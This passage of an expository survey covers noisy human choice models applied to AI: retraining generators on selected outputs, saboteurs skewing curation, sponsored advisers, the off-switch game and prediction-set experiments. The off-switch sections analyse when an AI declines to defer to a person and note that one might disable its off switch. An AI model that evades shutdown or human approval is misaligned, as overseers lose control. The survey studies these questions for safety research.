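The logit column levels off at 0.75 because the rivals' average weight becomes predictable. On a very large menu, the law of large numbers brings that average close to the generator's overall mean, and the output's own weight hardly affects the total. H(x) then approaches w(x) divided by the mean weight, so the selected outputs follow a distribution proportional to

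p(x) × exp(λu(x))

The KL-regularised rule, with the generator's distribution as the default, can describe the choices of a person who pays no information cost and has no habit to overcome. This person compares K outputs with some noise, and the generator's distribution affects the choice only because the outputs are drawn from it. A good fit to the rule is therefore not evidence that the person was economising on attention.

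In this example, a perfect chooser with two letters does as well as a noisy chooser with unlimited letters. Going from four letters to infinitely many gains the noisy chooser less than 6 percentage points, while judging the same four letters perfectly would gain 24. A designer might do better to make the letters easier to compare than to add more, especially since people probably read the tenth letter less carefully than the first, which the calculation doesn't account for.

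*Best-of-n sampling*, in which a program generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, automates the perfect chooser. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces the strict maximum with a logit pick, which makes the procedure identical to the K-choice model. The paper proves that the KL divergence between the large-menu distribution and the one from a menu of K is at most ln(1 + c²/K), where c is the standard deviation of the choice weights divided by their mean. It also argues that the divergence can't in general shrink faster than 1/K, though it does in the letter example, falling by a factor of about seven from 0.0077 at K = 4 to 0.0011 at K = 10.

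The bound is still useful because it shows that the large-menu formula is unsafe when c is large. Suppose only 1% of letters are good, but a good one has 100 times the choice weight of a bad one. The large-menu formula then predicts that half of the selected letters will be good. With a menu of four, the true figure is 3.8%, because 96% of menus contain no good letter. Anyone who fits the KL formula to picks from small menus would badly underestimate how much people like rare outputs.

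The large-menu result also shares a flaw of the logit rule, which counts identical copies as separate options. Suppose a generator produces only two distinct letters, a good one 1% of the time and a bad one 99% of the time, and the good one has three times the weight. Under the logit rule, people with a very large menu choose the good letter only 2.9% of the time. If they treat identical letters as one option, they choose it 75% of the time, and the generator's distribution no longer affects the result. Real menus probably fall between these two cases, depending on how alike the outputs look.

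### Retraining on what people pick

Developers can train the next version of a generator on the outputs people selected, and then collect selections from that version. Ferbach and colleagues assume that each new generator exactly reproduces the distribution of its training data. One round then multiplies p by the selection factor. With large menus, t rounds multiply it by exp(λu) t times, which gives

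p after t rounds ∝ original p × exp(tλu)

A single KL-regularised choice from the original generator would produce this result at precision tλ. With λ = 1, the penalty for departing from the original generator has a weight of 1/t. Developers who train on human feedback choose this weight to stop the model from drifting too far, but under repeated selection it falls every round without anyone setting it.

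The next table tracks the share of good letters, which starts at half. Its first row repeats figures from the table above.

| Round | Logit, K = 2 | Logit, K = 4 | Logit, very large K | Perfect chooser, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.938 |
| 2 | 0.742 | 0.843 | 0.900 | > 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.838 | 0.929 | 0.964 | > 0.999 |
| 4 | 0.906 | 0.970 | 0.988 | > 0.999 |

Noise in people's choices limits what they can get from one generator, but over repeated rounds it only slows selection. Even people who choose between two letters and often pick the worse one will eventually eliminate the bad letters.

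Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any utility with an upper limit, each round raises the average choice weight by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of the weights, divided by the highest possible weight. In the example with K = 4, the average rises from 2 to 2.39 after one round, above the guaranteed minimum of 2.25. The average stops rising only when the variance reaches zero, which means that all remaining outputs are equally good. If the original generator produced the best outputs with positive probability, the process converges to the original distribution restricted to those outputs.

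Selection doesn't remove all variety, because two letters with exactly the same utility keep their original proportions forever. But Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) show in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that when some outputs are almost as good as the best, a tiny change in utilities can make the process converge to a completely different set of outputs. This result describes the distant limit, though. If one of two tied letters gains 0.01 in utility, at λ = 1 and with large menus, the odds in its favour are still only 2.7 to 1 after 100 rounds. A developer is unlikely to retrain that many times before people's tastes change.

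Ferbach and colleagues tested the process without people. They used a dataset of small photographs in ten classes and defined an image's utility as the probability, according to an image classifier, that it showed a plane. In each round the generator made 50,000 images, and simulated K-way choices kept 2,500 for retraining. Over ten rounds, planes came to dominate the generated images. In another run, the utility was the probability the classifier assigned to an image's most likely class. This measure favours no class by design, but the class shares still became increasingly unequal, presumably because the classifier assigned higher probabilities to some classes than to others. Experiments in this line of research use formulas in place of people, so they test the theory of retraining and not the logit rule itself.

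### Mixing in real data

A developer can slow the loss of variety by adding fixed reference data, such as human-made images, to every round of training. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if reference data makes up more than (K − 1)/K of the training data, the generator stays within a fixed KL divergence of the reference data, however many rounds follow. Zhao and colleagues add that above the same threshold, the process converges to a single distribution from any starting point, and small changes in utilities have only small effects.

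To meet the threshold, more than 75% of the training data must be reference data for a menu of four, and more than 90% for a menu of ten. Zhao and colleagues do not establish what happens below the threshold in general, but the letter example suggests that much less reference data can be enough. With K = 4, if half of each training set is reference data and half the letters in that reference data are good, the share of good letters settles at 66%. For infinitely large menus, they prove convergence with any positive share of reference data, provided that the reference data contain some of the very best outputs and that no output has a choice weight close to zero.

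When Ferbach and colleagues made two thirds of the training data real in the confidence experiment, the class shares stayed roughly equal. Average utility still rose for a while and then levelled off. Including real data therefore preserves variety but keeps the generator from fully reaching what people like best.

### Users who disagree

Zhao and colleagues also account for differences between users by adding a random taste term to each output's utility. With large menus, an output's choice weight then becomes its average weight across tastes, and the earlier results still hold. But their model draws the taste term separately for every output on the menu, as if a different person scored each one, whereas a real user's taste applies to the whole menu.

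The difference matters for minority tastes. Suppose half the users give warm letters three times the weight of formal ones, the other half do the reverse, and 80% of the generator's letters are warm. If we average tastes letter by letter, warm and formal letters both have a weight of 2, and retraining leaves the share of warm letters at 80%. If instead each person picks from a large menu by their own taste, those who like warm letters pick one 92% of the time and those who like formal letters pick a warm one 57% of the time. The overall share of warm letters drops to 75%, and further rounds bring it to 50%. Both styles survive without any reference data, because the people who like the scarcer style keep selecting it. (With only two letters per menu the share would stay at 80%, since formal letters would too rarely be available.)

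Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, use the same kind of mixture to study sabotage. Some choosers are genuine users, and others deliberately pick outputs that users dislike. Wei and Zhang prove that the genuine users' average choice weight keeps rising if the two groups' weights are positively correlated across outputs. If the correlation is negative, the theorem no longer guarantees improvement.

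In the example with good and bad letters, suppose the saboteurs exactly reverse the weights and menus are large. Good letters still take over completely, though more slowly, as long as saboteurs make up no more than 25% of choosers. With 30% saboteurs, the share of good letters settles at 90%. The calculation is the same if that 30% are honest users who prefer the other kind of letter, so the kind they prefer makes up only 10% of the output. Wei and Zhang acknowledge that filtering out unusual selections as a defence may also remove the genuine preferences of a minority.

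Wei and Zhang simulated users who preferred photographs in a fixed order of classes, with planes first, and used a classifier to decide which class each image belonged to. When they altered 20% of the simulated comparisons at random, the generator still produced a fair proportion of images from the favourite classes, although results varied between runs. When they instead chose which 20% to alter to do the most damage, the generator came to produce mainly the least popular classes. Adding real data moved the output back towards the real mix of classes but did not restore the users' favourites. Random carelessness and organised manipulation can therefore have very different effects even when they change the same number of choices.

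In *The Alignment Game* (2025), Falahati, Amiri and colleagues consider two choosers who act in turn. The model's owner selects outputs for training, and the public then decides which released outputs to share. If the two have the same favourites, variety disappears exponentially fast. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive. If they have no favourites in common, the public can choose only within the range set by the owner's favourites.

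That last result depends on how the public's selections get back into training. Suppose menus are large and an output enters the next training set only if both the owner and the public select it. The two choice weights then multiply, so the order of selection stops mattering and the outputs with the highest combined utility come to dominate. If the owner values three outputs at 1, 0.8 and 0 and the public values them at 0, 0.8 and 1, the second output dominates, though it is neither side's favourite. The owner's advantage in the theorem comes from controlling what the generator learns, and choosing first would not be enough to produce it.

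Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the owner and the public have different favourites, the process cannot at once keep both favourites, give both sides equal influence and reach the same result from every starting generator. They present this as a limit on all repeated selection by logit choice. That seems too broad, because in the example with warm and formal letters, each group makes half the selections, both styles survive in equal shares, and any starting mix of the two leads to the same result. The theorem is better read as a warning about processes in which the two sides choose in sequence.

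### Preferences that move, and models that share data

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let utilities change with exposure, so that users' preferences move a little after every round towards the average features of the generator's current outputs. When preferences are fixed, the best outputs win from any start that includes them. But if preferences move and there is no reference data, any output whose features don't exactly match another's can win if it begins with a large enough advantage, because people come to like what they see.

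In Wei and colleagues' main experiment, the simulated user's preferences were a list of weights on the ten classes an image classifier could recognise. When the user initially preferred planes, the share of planes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. Cats took over instead when they were the initial preference. This demonstrates lock-in but provides little evidence about the effect of changing preferences. Preferences moved by only 1% per round, so after 20 rounds about 82% of the weight was still on the starting preference, and a user with fixed tastes would have produced much the same outcome. Wei and colleagues report that changing the speed of adaptation did not alter the overall pattern.

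When 90% of the training data was real, the class shares stayed close to equal from either starting point. Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data leads to a single outcome, but their condition is so strict that, at the precision they used (5), it would allow fewer than one selected output per ten billion training examples. The evidence that a practical amount of reference data can work therefore comes more from the experiment than from the theorem.

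They also show that the choice of reference data matters as much as the quantity. They aimed to keep four classes (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) above 8% each while the simulated user preferred planes. When the reference data was an even mix of classes and made up half of the training data, all four fell short. A mix designed to protect them succeeded with reference data making up only a third. The total cost was similar because images of the protected classes were more expensive to collect.

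Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, drop the assumption that a generator learns only from its own selected outputs. If two models also train on each other's outputs, more human selection for one model can make that model worse in the long run. For example, suppose people select captions that are one unit warmer but also one unit shorter. An image model trains on those captions, and its pictures then cause the next captions to lose two units of warmth for each unit of length lost. The captions end up one unit colder than they started, even though people consistently chose warmer ones.

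Zhang and colleagues also give a numerical example with captions and images in which the effect of selection changes sign. But its feedback is so strong that repeated retraining would move the models further and further from the balance point where Zhang and colleagues calculate the effect. The caption example above settles after two rounds, so the reversal can happen without an unstable loop. It does require selection to change something people aren't choosing for, and the other model to react strongly to that change.

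In simulations with simple numerical models, Zhang and colleagues found that more selection for one model improved that model. It also improved the other model when the two were weakly linked, but harmed it when they were strongly linked. They report that more selection also did not always help in experiments with image generators, where one simulated user liked warm colours and the other cool ones, or with small language models, where automatic scores for summarising and paraphrasing replaced human judgement. How often this happens between deployed models depends on how much they train on each other's outputs, which none of these experiments measured.

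## Games in which AI systems anticipate an imperfect chooser

The generators in the last section did not adapt to the noise in people's choices. But an AI system or its developer may expect a person to choose imperfectly and account for this when deciding what advice to give or whether to ask at all. Each side's best move then depends on what the other does, which makes the choice part of a game.

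### Several advisers with aims of their own

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who takes advice from several AI providers, whose goals all differ somewhat from the user's. In one example, a doctor consults models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are three drugs, each with its own sponsor, and each model's utility is the patient's outcome plus a bonus of 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. No single model shares the doctor's utility, but when we average the three models' utilities, the bonus is 0.1 whichever drug the doctor picks, so the average ranks the drugs as the doctor does.

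This condition, called *market alignment*, holds with error α if some weighted average of the providers' utilities, plus a constant, stays within α of the user's utility for every action and every state of the world. All utilities lie between 0 and 1, and α is zero in the drug example.

Each provider has information that the user lacks and commits in advance to a rule for conversing, much as a company releases a model with fixed weights. In every round, the user plainly reports the utility they currently expect from each action. At the end, they choose by quantal response, applying the logit rule to those expected utilities. The providers know that the user behaves this way, and in equilibrium no provider can gain by changing its rule alone.

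Under the logit rule, the user's expected utility is at most ln|A|/λ below the utility of the best action, where |A| is the number of actions. This is because a menu's value equals expected utility plus 1/λ times the entropy of the choice. That value is at least the utility of the best action, and the entropy is at most ln|A|.

Noise also has the benefit of limiting how much small changes in the user's estimates can shift their choice probabilities. Suppose the estimate for each action changes by at most ε. Each exponential in the logit rule then changes by a factor of at most exp(λε), and so does their sum, so each choice probability changes by a factor of at most exp(2λε). The absolute changes in probability, summed over all actions, total at most exp(2λε) − 1. The table gives both bounds for four actions and ε = 0.02.

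| λ | Most that noise can cost | Most that choices can shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 6.39 |

The last figure sets no real limit, since the total shift in choice probabilities can never exceed 2. Both bounds are loose. With four actions, the noise can reduce the expected payoff by at most about 0.60/λ, and at λ = 10 the choice probabilities can shift by a total of at most 0.20.

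### Why some noise helps

Suppose the doctor expects 0.51 from one drug and 0.50 from another, and a conversation with a different provider would have reversed the two estimates. A doctor who always picks the higher estimate would switch drugs. At λ = 10, the chance of prescribing the first drug would fall only from 52.5% to 47.5%. The doctor loses very little either way, but the sponsors care a lot about which drug the doctor prescribes, and the guarantee depends on their incentives.

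The proof uses the fact that no provider can gain in equilibrium by switching alone to honest reporting, which gives one inequality per provider. If the user would make nearly the same choices whichever provider switched, we can average these inequalities using the market weights. The weighted average of the providers' utilities is then at most slightly higher under honest reporting than in equilibrium. Since that average tracks the user's utility, the user does nearly as well in equilibrium as with an honest adviser. But if the user's choices depend heavily on which provider switched, the inequalities involve different outcomes and we can't combine them this way.

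If the user's estimates after an honest conversation are within ε of the truth, the theorem guarantees the user at least

best possible utility − 2α − 2ε − (exp(4λε) − 1) − ln|A|/λ

less a small allowance for conversations that fail. The best possible utility is what the user would get if they knew everything that they and the providers know between them. The exponent has a 4 because estimates from two conversations can err in opposite directions and so differ by 2ε.

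With four actions, ε = 0.02 and perfect market alignment, the shortfall is guaranteed to be at most 0.91 at λ = 2. At λ = 10 the formula gives a bound of 1.40, which guarantees nothing because utilities only range from 0 to 1. The bound is lowest at a precision of about λ = 3.6, where it is still 0.76. If ε were 0.001, the bound would fall to 0.15 at λ = 18.

Estimates that accurate require further assumptions. The user must start from the same prior beliefs as the providers and update them correctly. The user's information and the providers' must also be substitutes, meaning that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. Under these conditions, Collina and colleagues bound the error in terms of the conversation's length, but by their formula, guaranteeing an error of 0.02 with 99% probability takes about 19 billion billion rounds. Real conversations might settle much sooner,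 but the theorem is better evidence that competition can help a noisy user than of how much it would help.

The argument requires a user who loses little on average and whose choices change gradually as estimates change, so Thurstone's normal noise would work in place of the logit rule. But a user who takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random still switches abruptly when two estimates cross, so their mistakes bring no benefit.

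The providers also need to agree on λ. If they all assume the same wrong value, the guarantee for that value still holds, minus at most a further ln|A|/λ, where λ is the user's real precision. If they assume different values, the proof fails, because each provider's reason not to switch is based on a different pattern of user choices. Collina and colleagues suggest that a user could deliberately commit to quantal response. Software that randomised the user's choices at a published λ would let the providers know what to expect, though the user would be tempted to override it each time.

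### Competition without noise, and the experiments

A user who makes no errors can get a similar guarantee by evaluating all the providers in advance and then dealing only with the best one. Collina and colleagues prove that this user does at most 2α worse than with a perfectly aligned provider, without assuming anything about how information is distributed. The user would choose any provider that switched to the user's ideal rule, and the outcome would be the same whichever provider switched.

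Advisers with different aims may still fail to inform a chooser fully if they ignore one another. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, when two thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's and defence lawyer's utilities add up to the judge's. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones innocent. When the judge hears "innocent", the odds of guilt are even, and the judge acquits. The judge averages 1.67, compared with 2 under full information.

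The paper's experiments mostly test market alignment. In one, a language model with a fixed prompt stood in for the user and rated 1,000 moral scenarios, and 100 reworded prompts served as the imperfect AI systems. The best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single system. When the target was people's average film ratings, the reduction was 71–75%. Combinations of up to nine language models also came closer to individual people's survey answers than the best single model did. These results support the idea that a mixture can represent someone's views better than any one model. But α in the theorem is the largest gap anywhere, and the average error can be small even when some gaps are large.

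Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria in small simulated markets with up to five or six providers. The user's utility never fell below the theoretical bound and sometimes equalled it. Adding a second provider usually helped considerably. The simulated user chose one provider and then acted without error. None of the experiments tested the theorem about quantal response or had people choose after talking to competing AI systems.

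### One proposal and an off switch

With a single AI, the person's noise can do harm by giving the AI a reason not to ask. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider an AI that wants to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what a proposed action is worth to them. Call that value U. The AI can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or defer, which means letting the person approve or stop the action. Its incentive to defer is

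Δ = average of [P(approve) × U] − the larger of the average of U and 0

A person who never errs approves the action exactly when U is positive. Deferring to them is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the logit rule to model how an imperfect person accepts or rejects a proposal. In the earlier code example, a suggestion is worth 1 if good and −1 if bad. If the assistant is 70% sure that the suggestion is good, acting without asking is worth 0.40 on average. At λ = 1 the person judges correctly 73% of the time, so deferring is worth 0.43 and the assistant asks. If the assistant is 80% sure, acting is worth 0.60 and deferring 0.53, so it acts without asking. In this example, the assistant defers only when the person is more likely than the assistant to judge the suggestion correctly.

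If the AI is certain about U, any chance that the human will make a mistake removes its reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think refusing to defer is sometimes right, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

They also consider an AI whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any smooth approval curve, they show that

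Δ = σ² × (average slope of the approval curve) − |μ| × P(the person overrules the AI's best guess)

The slope measures how much more likely the person is to approve as U rises. The second term is the AI's expected loss if the person overruled it at random.

With the logit rule, the condition for deferring simplifies to λ > 2|μ|/σ². For an action whose value has size m, the AI's log-odds of getting the sign right are 2|μ|m/σ² and the person's are λm. The AI defers if the person's log-odds are higher. The next table compares the precision required for an action with an expected value of 1 with the precision required if the person's noise is normal with the same variance.

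| AI's uncertainty (σ) | Logit noise: λ needed | Normal noise: equivalent λ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

### What if people err when it matters?

The case for deferring depends much more on whether errors become rarer as stakes rise than on the exact shape of the noise. With μ = σ = 1, the AI defers to a logit chooser whose overall error rate is up to 16%. If the person were equally likely to err on trivial and serious matters, the limit would be about 7%. The limit is higher for a logit chooser because its mistakes mostly involve actions worth close to zero, where they do little damage. Goeree and colleagues' evidence that people don't always choose more precisely when payoffs grow therefore weakens the case for deferring.

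Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, try to do without both the normal belief and the logit rule. In their version the AI needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the person's chance of judging correctly in each case. The AI should prefer deferring to acting if the losses the person would prevent outweigh the gains they would block.

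The five-number formula works for people whose error rate depends only on whether the action is good or bad. Wängberg and colleagues present it as covering any kind of irrationality, but it multiplies the average gain by the average chance of approval, which assumes that people are no better at recognising very good actions than slightly good ones. With μ = σ = 1 and λ = 3, a logit chooser wrongly stops about 9% of good actions. The formula then implies that the AI should act without asking, although deferring is better.

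### Learning from comparisons, and options people can't compare

The versions above take the AI's belief about the person as given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the AI forms this belief from the person's past choices between pairs of options. The noise in the person's choices is normally distributed, and the main conclusions still hold. The AI has a reason to defer to a person who makes errors only if it is uncertain about their utility, and even then it may not defer.

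Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the AI learned from 30 noisy comparisons. An AI that kept only a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, while versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The simulations illustrate the theorem but don't test it on people, since the simulated person followed the noise model that the AI assumed. They also show that if communication carries a penalty, an AI that is certain never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes.

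People's choices can also look noisy because they are forced to choose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a person who cares about two things and has no fixed way to trade them off. When forced to choose, the person weighs the two slightly differently each time.

Suppose one draft is better than another by 1 on warmth and worse by 1 on accuracy. If the weight on warmth varies around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the warmer draft is better by 0.1 on average, and the person picks it 69% of the time. If a draft were better by 0.1 on both warmth and accuracy, the person would always pick it. The average difference is the same in both cases, but a logit model needs λ ≈ 8 to fit the first and infinite λ to fit the second, so no single λ describes this person. An AI that treats their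 varying choices as error may conclude that it shouldn't ask them.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that they can't compare two options. They prove that if this answer is allowed, deferring to an error-free person with two utilities is never dominated, meaning no alternative is clearly better. This is weaker than the original result, in which an uncertain AI had a positive reason to defer. When options are incomparable, the theory doesn't determine what the AI should do. If the person also makes ordinary errors, an AI that is certain about both utilities still has no reason to defer.

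### When the AI doesn't know λ

An AI that underestimates a person's precision, λ, will act alone when it should ask. If it is unsure about λ, it should average the person's approval probabilities over the possible values, because averaging λ itself gives the wrong answer. Suppose a reviewer of code suggestions is equally likely to be careful (λ = 4) or not reading (λ = 0). The reviewer's average accuracy is 74%, so an assistant that is 80% sure of its suggestion should go ahead. An assistant that used the average λ of 2 would expect 88% accuracy and ask.

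Choices alone can identify only the product of λ and the scale of utility, but the best decision about deferring depends only on that product. An AI can therefore learn what it needs from past choices if the person is equally precise when deciding whether to stop it. Benavoli and colleagues assume equal precision in both papers, and they also assume that the AI knows the noise level. But someone who compares drafts at leisure may be much less precise when a warning interrupts other work.

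Developers could make an AI defer more often by making it less certain, but this would also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in simulations that the AI is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that added uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. In their model, the AI can learn about U, the action's value to the person, only from the person's decision. They point out that if it had another source, it might disable the off switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

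In a later paper, Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving shutdown commands absolute priority over the task, so that no gain on the task could justify ignoring one. The AI would then obey no matter how noisy the person's judgement of the task was. Their model assumes that noise never affects the command itself, so it leaves out people who press the shutdown button by mistake.

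## Experiments in which an AI narrows the list of answers

The assistants in the last section relied on a formula to predict what the person would do. Researchers have compared such a formula with real people's choices in one kind of task, where an AI narrows the possible answers to a short list before a person names what a photograph shows. Every photograph has a correct label, so researchers can count mistakes.

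### How the system draws up the list

A short list like this, which serves as the person's menu, is called a *prediction set*. Developers usually build one using *conformal prediction*. They start with a classifier, a program that gives every label a score between 0 and 1. They run it on calibration photographs whose correct labels they know, and record how far the correct label's score is below 1. A large gap means the classifier was badly wrong.

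Suppose there are nine calibration photographs, and the developers want the correct label on the list at least 80% of the time. They sort the nine shortfalls (1 minus the correct label's score) and take the eighth smallest, because 80% of (9 + 1) is 8. If it is 0.88, the system lists every label that scores at least 0.12. A new photograph with scores of 0.50 for cat, 0.30 for dog, 0.15 for bear and 0.05 for all other labels combined gets the list cat, dog, bear. On average, the list includes the correct label at least 80% of the time, provided that new photographs come from the same source as the calibration ones. This holds even for a poor classifier, but its lists are longer.

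If the person must choose from the list, they will be wrong whenever it omits the correct label. Lowering the threshold for including a label makes such omissions rarer but adds wrong labels that the person might choose. The best threshold therefore depends on how people choose from lists.

### A logit model built from error rates

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, predict choices from a list using the mistakes people make without one. Suppose that people who see a set of noisy cat photographs, and can choose any label, answer cat 60% of the time, dog 25%, bear 10% and something else 5%. The model keeps the rates for the labels on the list and rescales them to add up to one:

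P(correct) = unaided rate for the correct label / sum of unaided rates for all labels on the list

| List shown | Predicted share answering "cat" |
|---|---|
| All labels | 0.60 |
| Cat, dog, bear | 0.63 |
| Cat, dog | 0.71 |
| Cat, bear | 0.86 |
| Dog, bear | 0 |

This is the logit rule with λ = 1 and each label's utility equal to the logarithm of its unaided rate. Utility here measures how convincing a label looks. Each correct label needs its own set of rates, since people mistake cats for dogs more often than trucks for dogs. The full model is therefore a mixture of logit rules, one for each correct label.

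The model assumes IIA when it rescales the rates. The unaided odds of cat against dog are 2.4 to 1, and the model keeps those odds on every list that contains both. In effect, when bear is removed, the model divides the people who would have chosen it between cat and dog in that ratio. The unaided data can't show whether people would actually divide this way, because the data contain only choices from the full set of labels.

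Straitouri and colleagues applied the logit model to 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, each with about 50 human answers. People alone were about 94.7% accurate, and the best of three classifiers was 96.4% accurate. Simulated people choosing from that classifier's lists reached 99.0%. But no real person used a list in this experiment, and the researchers used the same logit model to tune the lists and to simulate the choices.

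They also tested what happens when IIA fails. A setting p controls how much of the removed labels' weight shifts to the wrong labels that remain. At p = 1 all of it does, so a shorter list doesn't help unless it contains only the correct label. For the list of cat and dog, accuracy drops from 71% to 60%, the same as with no list. The simulated people still benefited from lists in the photograph experiment, because accurate classifiers often listed the correct label alone. The test is fairly gentle, because even at p = 1 people do no worse than they would alone whenever the correct label is on the list. It therefore leaves out short lists that make people more confused.

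Other researchers assume different choice rules. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who always finds the correct label if it is on the list, and a guesser who picks from the list at random. The expert follows a logit rule with infinite precision, and the guesser follows one with zero precision. If a one-label list is right 80% of the time and a four-label list contains the correct label 95% of the time, switching to the longer list raises the expert's accuracy from 80% to 95% but lowers the guesser's from 80% to about 24%.

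In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe strategies that people might use with a prediction set. They argue that it is unclear how the coverage guarantee relates to what decision makers want. The guesser illustrates their point by doing much worse with the list that contains the right answer more often.

### The best list under logit choice

Conformal prediction adds labels in the order of the classifier's scores. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can be the wrong order if people choose according to the logit model.

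Their example has three labels. Given what the classifier can see, label 1 is correct with probability 0.40, label 2 with probability 0.35 and label 3 with probability 0.25. When label 1 is correct, unaided people pick each label equally often. When label 2 or 3 is correct, they pick the correct label 60% of the time and label 1 the other 40%. The table shows the accuracy the logit model predicts.

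| List | If 1 is correct | If 2 is correct | If 3 is correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| {1, 2} | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.41 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

Conformal prediction can produce only the first three lists, and the best of those reaches 0.49. The list {2, 3} reaches 0.60 even though it leaves out label 1, the most likely label. People are drawn to that label when it is wrong but not much when it is right, so removing it prevents more mistakes than it causes.

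The result depends heavily on IIA. When label 2 is correct, 40% of people would have chosen label 1. Under IIA, they would all switch to label 2 if label 1 were removed, because nobody in the unaided data confused 2 with 3. But someone who thought the answer was label 1 may not know which of the other two is right. If these people guess evenly between 2 and 3, accuracy on {2, 3} is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, slightly worse than showing all three labels. The shorter list gives higher accuracy only if more than about 56% of them choose the correct label, which a developer can't determine from unaided error rates.

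De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best list under this model is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case when there are many labels. Even guaranteeing a rough approximation is hard. The proof uses the classic problem of finding the largest group in a network whose members are all connected to each other. Here the members are labels, and two labels are connected if people never mistake one for the other.

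They propose a greedy method that adds one label at a time, always the one that raises predicted accuracy the most (or lowers it the least), and keeps the best list found. It repeats this for the classifier's top label, its top two and so on. The predicted accuracy is never below that of the best conformal list that uses the same ranking. But the method can't find {2, 3} in the example, because it always starts with the classifier's top label. This is because the person has to pick the only label in a one-label list, so predicted accuracy equals the classifier's probability for that label. In the example, the method ends with all three labels and an accuracy of 0.49.

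In simulations, the greedy method did as well as a search through every possible list, so lists that leave out the label the classifier ranks highest seem to have offered little there. The greedy method's advantage over conformal lists came mostly from keeping easily confused labels off the same list. In one synthetic task, its lists were two to three times less likely than conformal lists to include both the correct label and the wrong label people most often mistake for it.

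In simulations based on human error rates for noisy photographs in 16 categories, the greedy lists raised accuracy from 91.9% to 92.5% at one noise level and from 86.0% to 87.4% at the highest. The gain was larger in synthetic tasks with many labels and inaccurate choosers, where accuracy rose in one case from 56.9% to 66.5%. But the simulated people followed exactly the logit model that the greedy method used. With real people, a modest error in that model could easily cancel a gain of one percentage point.

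### What people did with the lists

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) report the main human experiment, for which they collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 online participants. The task used 1,200 noisy photographs, each belonging to one of 16 categories such as cat, truck or oven. They worked out every list that a conformal system could produce from one classifier and 120 calibration photographs. This gave 16 lists per photograph, or 19,200 pairs of photograph and list, and the questionnaires covered all of them. The same photograph therefore appeared with lists of different lengths, and each pair received about ten answers on average.

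Participants choosing from all 16 labels were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%. To study list length, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez sorted the photographs into five levels of difficulty and looked only at lists that contained the correct label. People were more accurate with shorter lists, except on easy photographs, where they were nearly always right anyway.

The logit model predicts this pattern, but so does every other random utility model with fixed noise. The finding is evidence against theories in which a shorter list confuses people, at least on average. It doesn't test IIA, but an analyst could use the same data to do so by comparing the odds of cat against dog on short and long lists for the same photographs.

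The lists also don't isolate the effect of length, because labels are always added in order of the classifier's scores. The first wrong labels to appear are the ones it scores highest, and people may find these more tempting. A wrong label in third place is probably more tempting than one in 16th.

Some participants used a strict version of the system, in which they had to choose from the list. Others used a lenient version with an extra option, "Other", that let them pick any label. The strict version gave higher accuracy at all the thresholds that worked reasonably well, even though the lenient version let people choose the correct label when the list omitted it. At extreme thresholds, accuracy became similar because the lists were often empty, and both versions then let people choose from every label.

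To explain this, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared two kinds of answer in the lenient version. People found the correct label outside the list less often than they answered wrongly when the list contained it. That comparison overstates the harm done by the "Other" option, because the wrong answers include labels picked from the list, a mistake that is also possible in the strict version. The difference in overall accuracy is better evidence, and it suggests that people were not good at judging when to distrust the list.

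### Tuning the lists without the logit model

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also searched for the best threshold by trial and error. With 120 calibration photographs, there are only 120 thresholds to compare. Their algorithms show someone a list and use the answer to infer how other thresholds would have done. The researchers assume that a person who correctly picks cat from cat, dog and bear would also have picked cat from any shorter list containing it. If the person wrongly picks dog, they assume that a longer list would also have led to a mistake. Any list without cat counts as a failure.

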